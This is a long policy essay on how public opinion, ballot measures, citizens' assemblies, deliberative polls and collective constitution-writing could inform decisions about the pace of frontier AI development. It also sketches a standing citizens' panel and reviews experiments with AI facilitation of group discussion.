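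An association still doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Trump promoted them enthusiastically, so a voter who had turned against him over prices or the war with Iran might have turned against data centres as well. The survey also measured intentions three months before the election. Reason cites advertising data suggesting that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their campaigns did worse than those who didn't. That is weak evidence in the other direction, because candidates in difficult races may have been the most likely to campaign on the issue, and many Republicans had adopted the same position by then.

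Campaign groups claim much more. The environmental group Climate Power, which wants Democrats to keep campaigning on data centres, says an exit poll it released with Hart Research gave them a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). But a party can have a large advantage on an issue that decides very few votes. CBS News's account of how the Democrats won attributes the result to the economy and Trump and doesn't mention AI. Nobody has shown that the data centre issue decided a race, though it may have mattered in a close one.

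The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding on data centres directly. The side opposed to data centres won 39 of 41 measures by Reason's count and 40 by Talking Points Memo's. Most of the measures would ban or restrict data centres. Politicians also changed their policies before the vote. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new data centre permits but still lost the election.

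None of these votes was about how capable AI should become. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. But if enough places refuse data centres, developers will have less computing power, so local votes about water and noise could still slow AI development.

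### What a poll leaves out

A typical poll gives people a few seconds to answer and doesn't check what they know. Gallup, for example, didn't ask which safety rules Americans wanted to keep, so someone thinking of rules against stealing personal data and someone thinking of a limit on self-improving AI would have given the same answer.

Polls can measure how strongly people feel, but many don't. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Only 2% called it extremely good, while 17% called it extremely bad. Opponents therefore seem more likely than supporters to act on their views.

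In the same poll, a third of Americans said the growth of AI carried a *high* risk of human extinction. If they meant this literally, the risk ought to be among the most urgent issues in politics. Yet EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that voters put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. The poll doesn't show whether respondents think the danger is distant, think politicians can't reduce it, or said "high risk" just to express dislike.

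It is also hard to tell from a poll whether people would make sacrifices for what they say they want. RAND points out that DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in American app stores in January 2025, although Americans say they care about staying ahead of China. The ballot measures are more convincing here because voters could lose something by them. In earlier CBS polling, more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, yet communities voted against data centres. Slower development of frontier AI would have different drawbacks, such as a medicine arriving a year later, and the pollsters who offered a choice between speed and caution mentioned no such drawback.

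Perhaps the most important limit is that people can choose only from the options a poll offers. Voters in Fox's poll chose between caution and staying ahead of China, but delaying only the release of new models might give the United States some of both. Other options include Amodei's proposed wait between models, and approving medical AI faster while developing superintelligence more slowly. Few respondents will have heard of these ideas, let alone the objections to them, and some might change their minds if they had time to discuss them with others.

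## What happens when citizens deliberate about AI?

In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen people spend days on a question that poll respondents answer in seconds. Governments and a university have held assemblies on AI, and AI companies have run looser versions. In the two European assemblies that measured changes in members' attitudes, members became more favourable to AI but still asked for more rules. Almost nobody has asked assembly members how fast AI should be developed.

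### From the question to the official reply

A citizens' assembly starts when a commissioner, usually a government or parliament, sets a question and hires organisers. The organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen people, most of whom ignore the letter. They then select members by lottery from those who volunteer, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members question experts, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, draft recommendations and vote on them. The commissioner then replies to the recommendations.

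Somebody makes choices at every step that can affect the result:

| Step | Who controls it | How it can bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Commissioner | It may leave out options or assume that AI is the solution |
| Selection by lot | Organisers | Only people with time and interest volunteer |
| Evidence | Organisers, sometimes with an oversight committee | Members may never hear an important argument |
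| Small groups | Facilitators | Confident speakers can dominate |
| Voting | Organisers set the rules and members vote | A high threshold removes disputed ideas, and an open vote can discourage dissent |
| Official reply | Commissioner | It can adopt the convenient parts and ignore the rest |

An assembly has no power of its own, so politicians may break even a firm promise to it. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–2020 climate assembly "without filter". He then rejected three of the 149 outright, and the government and parliament weakened many others.

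A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures how discussion changes individual opinions. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the same questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree on a joint text, which reduces the pressure to conform, but they can't add options to the questionnaire.

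Careful deliberative polls also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. Events in the news may explain four points of the participants' rise, which leaves about eight points attributable to deliberation.

### Forty citizens in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 people met over two weekends for a citizens' assembly on AI at EPFL, a Swiss federal university of technology. EPFL's AI centre organised it with the University of Geneva, and Demoscan, which specialises in such events, led the discussions. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, and 734 answered a questionnaire about AI. The lottery drew from the 177 respondents who were willing and able to attend all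 four days, only 2.5% of the people invited.

These volunteers were more likely than all respondents to have a degree (49% compared with 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the political right (7% compared with 11%). The organisers weighted the draw to correct for this, and 37.5% of the final group had degrees. The organisers don't list attitude to AI among the criteria for the draw, although their questionnaire asked about it. An assembly can therefore match the population in age and education but still have too many people who are enthusiastic or worried about AI.

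The members were asked to choose the most important issues and make proposals to politicians and society, rather than answer a single question. In the first weekend they heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they reduced these to five issues, and a small group worked on each. On the last day the whole assembly debated the groups' proposals, voted where necessary and edited the wording on a large screen.

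They asked for a federal AI office, lasting funding for research and more public education about AI. To protect workers, they proposed retraining and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label for human-made work, stronger copyright, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force against cybercrime. (EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, though its English text lists 19.)

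The request for research funding shows why it matters who chooses the evidence. Marcel Salathé, the AI centre's co-director, covered Swiss AI projects in the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day. The members later named EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped build, as examples of what to fund. They may have wanted this anyway, since 57% of respondents in the earlier survey had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average, but they would have struggled to notice if an argument had been left out.

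Nenad Stojanović, who co-founded Demoscan, says in EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* that an assembly "transforms intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". The members' priorities differed from the survey respondents'. Respondents could name up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and only 9% of their answers were about unemployment and support for workers, but the assembly made work one of its five issues. Discussion may have changed people's minds, or the assembly may have included work because it had room for five issues rather than two.

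The 39 members who completed a final questionnaire reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. No public authority commissioned the assembly, so none was obliged to respond, and neither the Swiss government nor parliament appears to have done so. Salathé hopes to extend the process to the rest of the country.

### Belgium's panel and its before-and-after scores

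Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens in 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The Belgian presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), says that 16,200 invitations brought 1,170 volunteers, though the foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, puts the number at 1,070. The organisers sent half the invitations to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. They also paid each member €320 and arranged child care. Even so, 47% of the members had some higher education, compared with a target of 41%.

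The panel met for three weekends between February and April. It considered how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications and let the members choose the themes. They encouraged a general vision over specific recommendations, partly because technical details could soon be out of date.

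The members produced nine key messages. They said AI should help workers without replacing them, and suggested exploring a robot tax and a universal basic income. They wanted more education about AI, more European investment, several strong European companies instead of one, and more attention to AI's energy and water use. They also wanted the EU to treat deepfakes as high risk, and they wanted people to be involved throughout important decisions, such as medical diagnoses.

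Almost everyone approved all nine messages, but members were voting on whether to include each one in the report, which is a weaker test than whether they agreed with every part of it. One member abstained on the last message because he felt he had hardly been able to join the debate, although he agreed with its content.

The members answered the same questionnaire at the start and end:

| Question or statement | Average before, out of 5 | Average after |
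|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, an increase of 46%, though the organisers report it as 26%. They also say the scores confirm that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes, but without a control group, the scores can't show what caused the change. For example, a good product demonstration can increase trust in AI without any deliberation.

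The employment score is particularly hard to interpret. By the end, members on average disagreed that AI threatens employment, yet in their report they warned of lost pay, higher unemployment and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they had come to see these dangers as manageable. A politician who saw only the score would think they wanted much less protection for workers than they asked for.

At the closing event on 25 May, Belgium's prime minister said the results "can feed into" EU policies, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. He also invited the members to meet him. A European Commission representative said the report would be useful to the next Commission. Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, likewise says in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the results will help inform the Commission's AI strategy. None of these statements committed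 anyone to a specific measure.

The timing didn't help. The panel asked for deepfakes to be reclassified after negotiators had finished the EU's AI Act, too late to affect the original text. Belgium also held elections two weeks after the closing event, and the prime minister resigned. Asking for a general vision probably made it even easier for officials to agree without doing anything.

### How the question limits the answer

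The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave its assembly a much narrower question. From April to June 2026, 78 people met on eight days to discuss how digital progress and AI could support "a self-determined life well into old age", including during illness or care. The organisers had invited 5,000 people, and 376 applied, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026).

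The members proposed a chatbot that would answer questions about long-term care and submit applications to the relevant agencies. They also wanted a single platform for care apps, minimum standards for those apps, and widespread use of robots in nursing homes to relieve staff. But they insisted that local people, such as neighbourhood nurses, supplement the chatbot, and they asked for more multigenerational housing.

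Members had to say how AI can help older people. They could ask for human alternatives, and did, but whether companies are developing frontier AI too quickly was outside their task, so they had little reason to discuss it. *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* (2026) also quotes a statement that the process would "strengthen trust in digital solutions". This is an odd promise, because members should be free to conclude that some of those solutions don't deserve trust.

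A narrow question also has advantages. The members spent eight days on care for older people, twice as long as the Swiss assembly spent on AI as a whole, and their proposals are specific enough for officials to estimate their cost. The state parliament has power over some of what they discussed. It promised a debate open to all its members, followed by a committee discussion, which is a clearer procedure than the Belgian panel got.

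A consultation can involve many people without much deliberation. France's *Dialogue national IA* (2025), an online consultation on how AI could improve people's lives while limiting the risks, had 33,922 participants. They submitted 1,025 proposals and cast 102,236 votes, an average of about three each. This kind of consultation is good for collecting ideas, but someone who casts three votes has little chance to learn about a subject or reconsider an opinion.

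### Letting the public write rules for Claude

Anthropic trains Claude partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the judgements of crowdworkers who rate a model's answers. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gives this as its reason for choosing the method for a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution (*CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*).

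In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and location, but accepted only people who already knew something about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

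Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* calls this "an online deliberation process", but it was closer to a poll in which the participants wrote most of the statements. They didn't hear from experts or discuss the statements with each other.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that the training couldn't fulfil, leaving 275 statements. The researchers then chose among them by "group-aware consensus". Polis divides participants into groups that vote alike, in this case two, and estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement. The score is

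(probability of agreement in group A) × (probability of agreement in group B).

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74 and the statement passes. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.69 and it fails, even though about 88% of all participants support it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the method involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly right, because a minority can block a statement if it is large enough to form one of the groups, though not if it is a small minority within a group. A more serious problem for a question like racing is that the method drops disputed statements without resolving the dispute. It dropped both a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that AI should put individual liberty before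 collective welfare. If the two groups disagreed about pausing AI development, the method would probably drop the statements for and against a pause too.

Anthropic trained two small test models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and maths, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test of stereotyping, the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories.

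It is unclear how well either model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and according to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows a specific principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same practice questions, which it called "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may not have applied to those questions.

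Anthropic never replaced the constitution for the Claude that customers use with the public's version. But it did add one principle from the experiment, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with feedback from outside experts.

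### OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions and software that searches for statements people with opposing views can accept. OpenAI said at the start that it didn't intend the results to be binding.

In its January 2024 report on the projects, OpenAI said some teams had found that people's views changed often, sometimes from day to day. Teams had also struggled to recruit people with little access to technology. OpenAI then set up a team to work on using public input in its models. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to difficult questions, and used the results to revise parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. This gave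 the public some influence over a product, though participants were ranking answers rather than deliberating.

Meta's community forums came much closer to deliberation. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should give advice and interact with people. After deliberating, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that use past conversations and chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know. Meta held a second forum in 2024 on AI agents, with participants from countries including India and Nigeria.

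These are useful questions about products, and a company can act on the answers quickly. The participants' answers also suited Meta, which wanted to build chatbots with memory and personality. That doesn't make the answers wrong, but Meta chose the subject, and asking how a chatbot should behave leaves the company free to decide how soon to build a more powerful one.

### Has anyone asked about the race?

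No completed citizens' assembly or deliberative poll appears to have asked its members whether AI developers should race, slow down or pause. None appears to have focused mainly on catastrophic risk or military AI.

A few exercises have come close to a citizens' assembly on AI. During the week of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, a British panel of 11 people, drawn by lot, followed public events about AI. The panel recommended a global body to govern AI, but 11 people are too few to represent a country. In late 2025 Project Save the World, a peace group, held five weeks of discussions about AI. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these discussions as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work. But the participants were members of the project who had signed up, so they were probably more worried about global dangers than most people.

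In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, almost as many as worried about privacy. The assembly's members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. But none of their proposals would directly slow the development of more capable models. They could have proposed this, since they chose their own issues rather than answering a narrow question. They may have cared more about work and education, heard too little about frontier development, or thought that Switzerland could do little about American companies.

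The Belgian panel raised international competition without being asked. Its members wanted the EU to invest more in AI and make decisions faster to compete with other major powers. They also wanted it to lead global agreements on AI, including basic rules for armed conflict. They recognised that such agreements might slow Europe down and benefit its rivals, and asked for a "balance" between promoting European values and developing AI quickly. They also suggested that willing countries could begin without the others, as they did with the treaty banning landmines. Nobody made the members choose between speed and restraint, so it isn't clear how far behind they would let Europe fall to get an agreement.

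The panel members were more specific about war. They wanted humans to remain responsible, but they could accept a machine's decision if people had been involved in what went into it and had control over the data the machine used. They thought AI might hit targets more accurately and, because it has no emotions, might sometimes decide against entering a conflict. The foreign ministry's summary says that AI should never decide without a human involved, particularly on whether to bomb targets. It omits the conditions under which the panel would accept a machine's decision, so a minister who read only the summary would think the citizens were stricter than they were.

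## Can public deliberation inform decisions made at the speed of a race?

Citizens can decide in advance how much risk they will accept from AI, because the answer doesn't depend on the details of the latest model. They are less able to judge a new model within weeks, and a citizens' assembly can do almost nothing about an attack in progress. Completed assemblies on AI offer little evidence about such decisions, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects and from experiments.

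### What the public can decide

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four jobs an assembly might do. Assemblies are well suited to setting out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging later whether officials acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. In an emergency officials have to act at once, but an assembly could help settle beforehand what they are allowed to do.

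The decisions in an AI race divide in a similar way:

| Decision | What it depends on | How the public could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk of disaster to accept, and who should bear it | Mostly values | Set limits in advance |
| What a lead over China is worth | Values and intelligence about China | Say how bad each outcome would be |
| Where to set a test's pass mark | Values and technical estimates | Choose between kinds of error |
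| Whether a model passes the test | Technical evidence | Very little |
| How to stop escaped agents | Urgent technical work | Limit officials' powers in advance |
| Whether officials kept to the limits | Values and the record of events | Review the decision afterwards |

More testing may show how dangerous an AI system is, but it can't settle disagreements about values, such as how much danger the system's benefits are worth. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei would rather continue at a slower pace, partly because of the benefits he expects.

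Citizens could change a decision without disputing any of the experts' estimates. In the earlier example, the United States races because it considers a loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad. If citizens thought losing control was more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance, the same probabilities (10% and 20%) would favour holding back.

Value judgments and technical questions are hardest to separate in the design of a safety test. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous. With a strict pass mark, a test misses 2% of the dangerous models and wrongly holds up 30% of the safe ones. With a lenient pass mark, it misses 10% and wrongly holds up 5%. Over 100 models, the strict mark prevents 0.4 more dangerous releases than the lenient one and holds up about 24 more safe models, or about 60 needless delays for each additional dangerous release prevented. Engineers can estimate the error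 rates, but they have no special authority to decide whether 60 delays are too many.

No rule can settle all such choices in advance. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared safety standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* likewise says that proper testing involves many judgement calls that depend on context. Evaluators could record the important ones so that citizens can review them later.

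### Too slow, too secret, too technical, too risky

Public deliberation can be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates helped rewrite the American formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that the public can deliberate at several speeds. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes that AI chatbots first ask people around the world what they want from the technology, which could produce a draft statement within months. Participants would then revise the draft in live online discussions. Conclusions from national assemblies and a final global assembly could later replace it, but if time ran out, governments would at least have the draft. Landemore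 concedes that a draft from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. A government in a hurry might also treat it as final. A simpler answer is that citizens can settle many value questions before anyone faces a deadline.

Secret evidence is a problem mainly for questions of fact. If officials can't reveal how far behind China is, they can ask citizens what they would want if the American lead were three, six or 12 months, and then apply the answer that fits the secret estimate. Somebody independent would have to check that they applied the right one. Under LawAI's proposal, Congress would have to approve certain high-risk government uses of AI, and a new congressional office with security-cleared staff would examine the classified proposals. The same staff could check the evidence for a citizens' panel. There is a precedent in American criminal trials, where a judge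 can let prosecutors give jurors an unclassified summary in place of classified evidence. But a summary can mislead, so a panel would need someone to challenge it, as a defence lawyer can at trial.

Citizens also know much less about AI than engineers do, though so do most legislators. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes a deliberative poll on the use of AI in placing refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and deciding on parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI as they learned about the cases. The poll had a control group, so it is better evidence than the Belgian panel's scores that learning can change people's views. It doesn't show that the new views were wiser, and briefings mostly from AI's supporters could produce the same shift. Citizens need to understand what a test's errors would mean for them, but they don't need to be able to run the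 test.

The objection most directly about the race is that rivals who don't consult anyone will gain an advantage. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the race to a stag hunt (also called an assurance game), in which hunters who trust one another catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the others to leave settles for a hare. They argue that rivals need a way to verify restraint and a witness they all believe. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who apply the labs' own thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both labs and governments.

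Such an assembly might make a common standard look fairer, but it would need Chinese members who could speak freely. Its members also couldn't detect a secret training run, so Landemore and Tang's argument doesn't remove the need for inspections.

A single country can consult its citizens without losing any of its lead. Developers can keep working while a panel sets general limits, and a panel that reviews a model can meet during a waiting period the law already requires. The country loses time only if citizens ask for more caution than officials would have chosen, so anyone who opposes consultation because of the delay is objecting to what the public might say.

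### Five ways to ask

| Route | Typical time | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | Days or weeks | Legislators can demand documents and hear secret evidence in private | They choose the witnesses, who are mostly experts and lobbyists |
| Open consultation | Weeks for comments, months for a decision | Anyone can contribute | Respondents select themselves, and officials can ignore them |
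| Referendum | Many months | The result can bind a government | Voters can only say yes or no |
| Standing citizens' panel | Weeks, once it exists | Members are informed and resemble the population | It has no power unless a law gives it some |
| Global assembly | Months or years | It includes people whose countries build no frontier models | No world government can carry out its proposals |

In February 2025, the White House invited public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and it had received more than 10,000 when the process closed on 15 March. Over 400 actors, directors and musicians asked the White House to protect copyright, while OpenAI and Google wanted freedom to train on copyrighted material. The plan, published in July, did not address copyright, so neither side got an answer. The consultation collected a wide range of demands quickly, but it did not require anyone to weigh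 them against each other in public.

A referendum on frontier AI would be difficult to arrange in the United States, which has no national referendums. It would also suit only simple questions, such as whether to ban superintelligence, and not technical ones, such as where to set the pass mark for a safety test.

Connected by Data, a British organisation, published five templates for global deliberation on AI in 2024. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, outlines them:

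- Regional panels could comment on scientific reports and send delegates to AI summits.
- An independent global assembly, with members drawn by lot, could work alongside assemblies that communities organise themselves.
- Partners in many countries could hold local dialogues to a common plan and combine the findings in a global report.
- Digital platforms could support discussion among very large numbers of people.
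- An expert body could pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI.

The last template, using an existing assembly, is probably the quickest because the staff and procedures are already in place. Brussels is trying something similar. Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that the region's climate assembly is devoting its fourth edition, with about 65 residents, to sustainable digital technology. That subject is much narrower than the pace of frontier AI, and a city region has no power over American developers.

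A global assembly has the strongest claim to speak for everyone at risk. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hope one could counterbalance national rivalry. The campaign for such deliberation, Citizens' Track on AI, warns that AI governance without the public will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash, according to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The votes against data centres give that warning some support. But in September 2026 the campaign was still designing community assemblies, so a global body is unlikely to influence the next few frontier models.

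Calls for national assemblies are also increasing. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that 99 people at a one-day event called for a permanent one in Britain. The participants included officials, health service staff and financiers, so their request doesn't show what a randomly selected group of Britons would want. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee included an assembly on "AI policy and ethics" among its 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

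### Why Ireland changed its constitution and France diluted its climate plan

Ireland's best-known assembly shows that ordinary citizens can influence a major decision. In 2016 parliament asked 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider several subjects, including the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's. The members spent five weekends on the amendment between November 2016 and April 2017. In the final votes, 87% opposed keeping the clause unchanged, and 64% favoured making abortion available without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied their report and backed repeal in December 2017. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved repeal.

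The assembly probably influenced politicians more than it did voters. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. Politicians had avoided the subject for years, and the assembly showed them that citizens who had heard both sides would support more change than many politicians had expected.

France's climate convention was larger and more expensive. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 citizens met for seven sessions to propose ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, while respecting social justice. For example, they proposed ending domestic flights on routes where the train took under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours. The convention influenced the law, but far less than Macron's "without filter" promise had led its members to expect. When they met again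 in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The Irish members considered one clause, which parliament couldn't change without a referendum, so their recommendation had a clear next step. The French members' many proposals would have affected most of the economy. Ministers and legislators could adopt the cheap ones and weaken the rest, and industries could lobby against each one separately. Parliament was also free to reject what Macron had promised. Public support mattered too. Irish opinion had moved towards legal abortion before the referendum, whereas many French people who wanted lower emissions disliked particular measures to reduce them.

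Two cases can't show which difference mattered most, and Ireland's method doesn't always work. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly, though the government had changed the assembly's proposed wording. Still, a panel on frontier AI would face a situation closer to France's, with powerful companies that stand to lose money and a government that wants growth. An assembly on "AI policy and ethics" would also have a subject as broad as France's. It would have a better chance with a few precise questions and a legislature that had agreed beforehand when to vote on the answers.

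### An illustrative standing panel

A standing panel could apply these lessons to the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants before a new model helps build its successor. The design below is illustrative, and no government has adopted it.

A country could draw a panel of 100 members by lot for two-year terms and train them for three months. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests the same size, term and training period for a council that would choose between constitutions for AI models. Over the next six months, the panel would set limits while no model is awaiting a release decision. It would decide, for example, how many needless delays it would accept to prevent one dangerous release, and what officials may do in an emergency without asking anyone. The legislature would then vote on the limits, and an agency would apply them.

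The panel meets again when a developer reports that a model has crossed a new capability threshold:

| Days after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–21 | Evaluators test the model and write a summary, and cleared staff check it against any secret evidence |
| 22–26 | Members read the summary and send questions |
| 27–28 | Members question the evaluators, the developer and critics |
| 41–42 | Members discuss whether the panel's limits fit the new evidence |
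| 55–56 | Members agree recommendations and vote |
| 60 | The panel publishes its report |
| 61–90 | The agency replies and decides whether to extend the wait |

The Belgian AI panel met on three weekends and the Swiss assembly on two. A panel that meets on three weekends can report within 60 days, but the agency has time to reply only if the wait lasts 90 days. If the weekends were consecutive, the panel could report by about day 46, leaving two weeks for a reply within a 60-day wait. Members with children or weekend jobs would find that schedule difficult, and nobody would have much time to check a disputed claim between meetings.

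A newly recruited assembly couldn't meet either deadline. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament on cutting emissions, sent their invitations in November 2019. The members first met about 11 weeks later and published their final report in September 2020.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000 for 108 members over six weekends, or roughly £800 per member per weekend. The French convention cost more than €5 million, or about €5,000 per member for each three-day session. At those rates, recalling 100 members for three weekends would cost between £240,000 and €1.5 million, far less than a delay can cost a developer.

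The members would run out of time sooner. If developers reported six new thresholds a year, each member would give up 18 weekends. Splitting the panel into three groups would reduce this to six weekends each, but small groups are less reliable. A view that 60% of the public holds would be in the minority about 12% of the time in a random group of 33, compared with about 2% in a group of 100. A small group should therefore apply the full panel's limits and leave any changes to all 100 members. If AI sped up research as much as in the earlier example of the 90-day wait, a new recall would eventually start before the last one had finished.

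The evaluators might also need more than three weeks, and a panel can't deliberate well about unfinished tests. Companies would have two years to lobby the panel, so the organisers might have to keep the members' names private until each term ended. But even if every recall came too late, the agency would still have the limits the panel had set in advance.

### Could AI speed up the discussion?

AI can already do some of the work of a citizens' assembly. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies*, McKinney identifies 11 possible uses over the course of an assembly and thinks they could improve assemblies if organisers proceed cautiously.

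The best-known tool is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The software combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the software writes a revised set for another vote. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

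In a 2024 experiment, about 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, report that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After members criticised them, the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, which some people might welcome but the participants hadn't chosen.

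A statement that everyone accepts can also be useless. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* relays an objection from the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. A panel on AI could easily agree that developers should be "fast but responsible", but a regulator would learn nothing from that. A vote of 60 to 40 on a specific limit, with the minority's reasons attached, would be more informative.

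Later experiments put AI into live group chats. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and the best candidate was clear only when they combined it. A language model that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for neglected options. With this help, 57% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 33% of groups without it.

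*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities, a question of values with no right answer. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, most often saying that it made the discussion more inclusive, although quieter members spoke no more than before. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI had influenced the result.

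The researchers found the shifts in an exploratory analysis, so other studies should try to replicate them. Both experiments also relied on very short chats between strangers, which are very different from three weekends of discussion. Still, a shift of five points could reverse a close vote on a safety limit, and Parisi and colleagues' results suggest that panel members might not notice the shift. AI facilitation looks more useful for ensuring that a panel hears all the evidence than for helping it decide what risk to accept.

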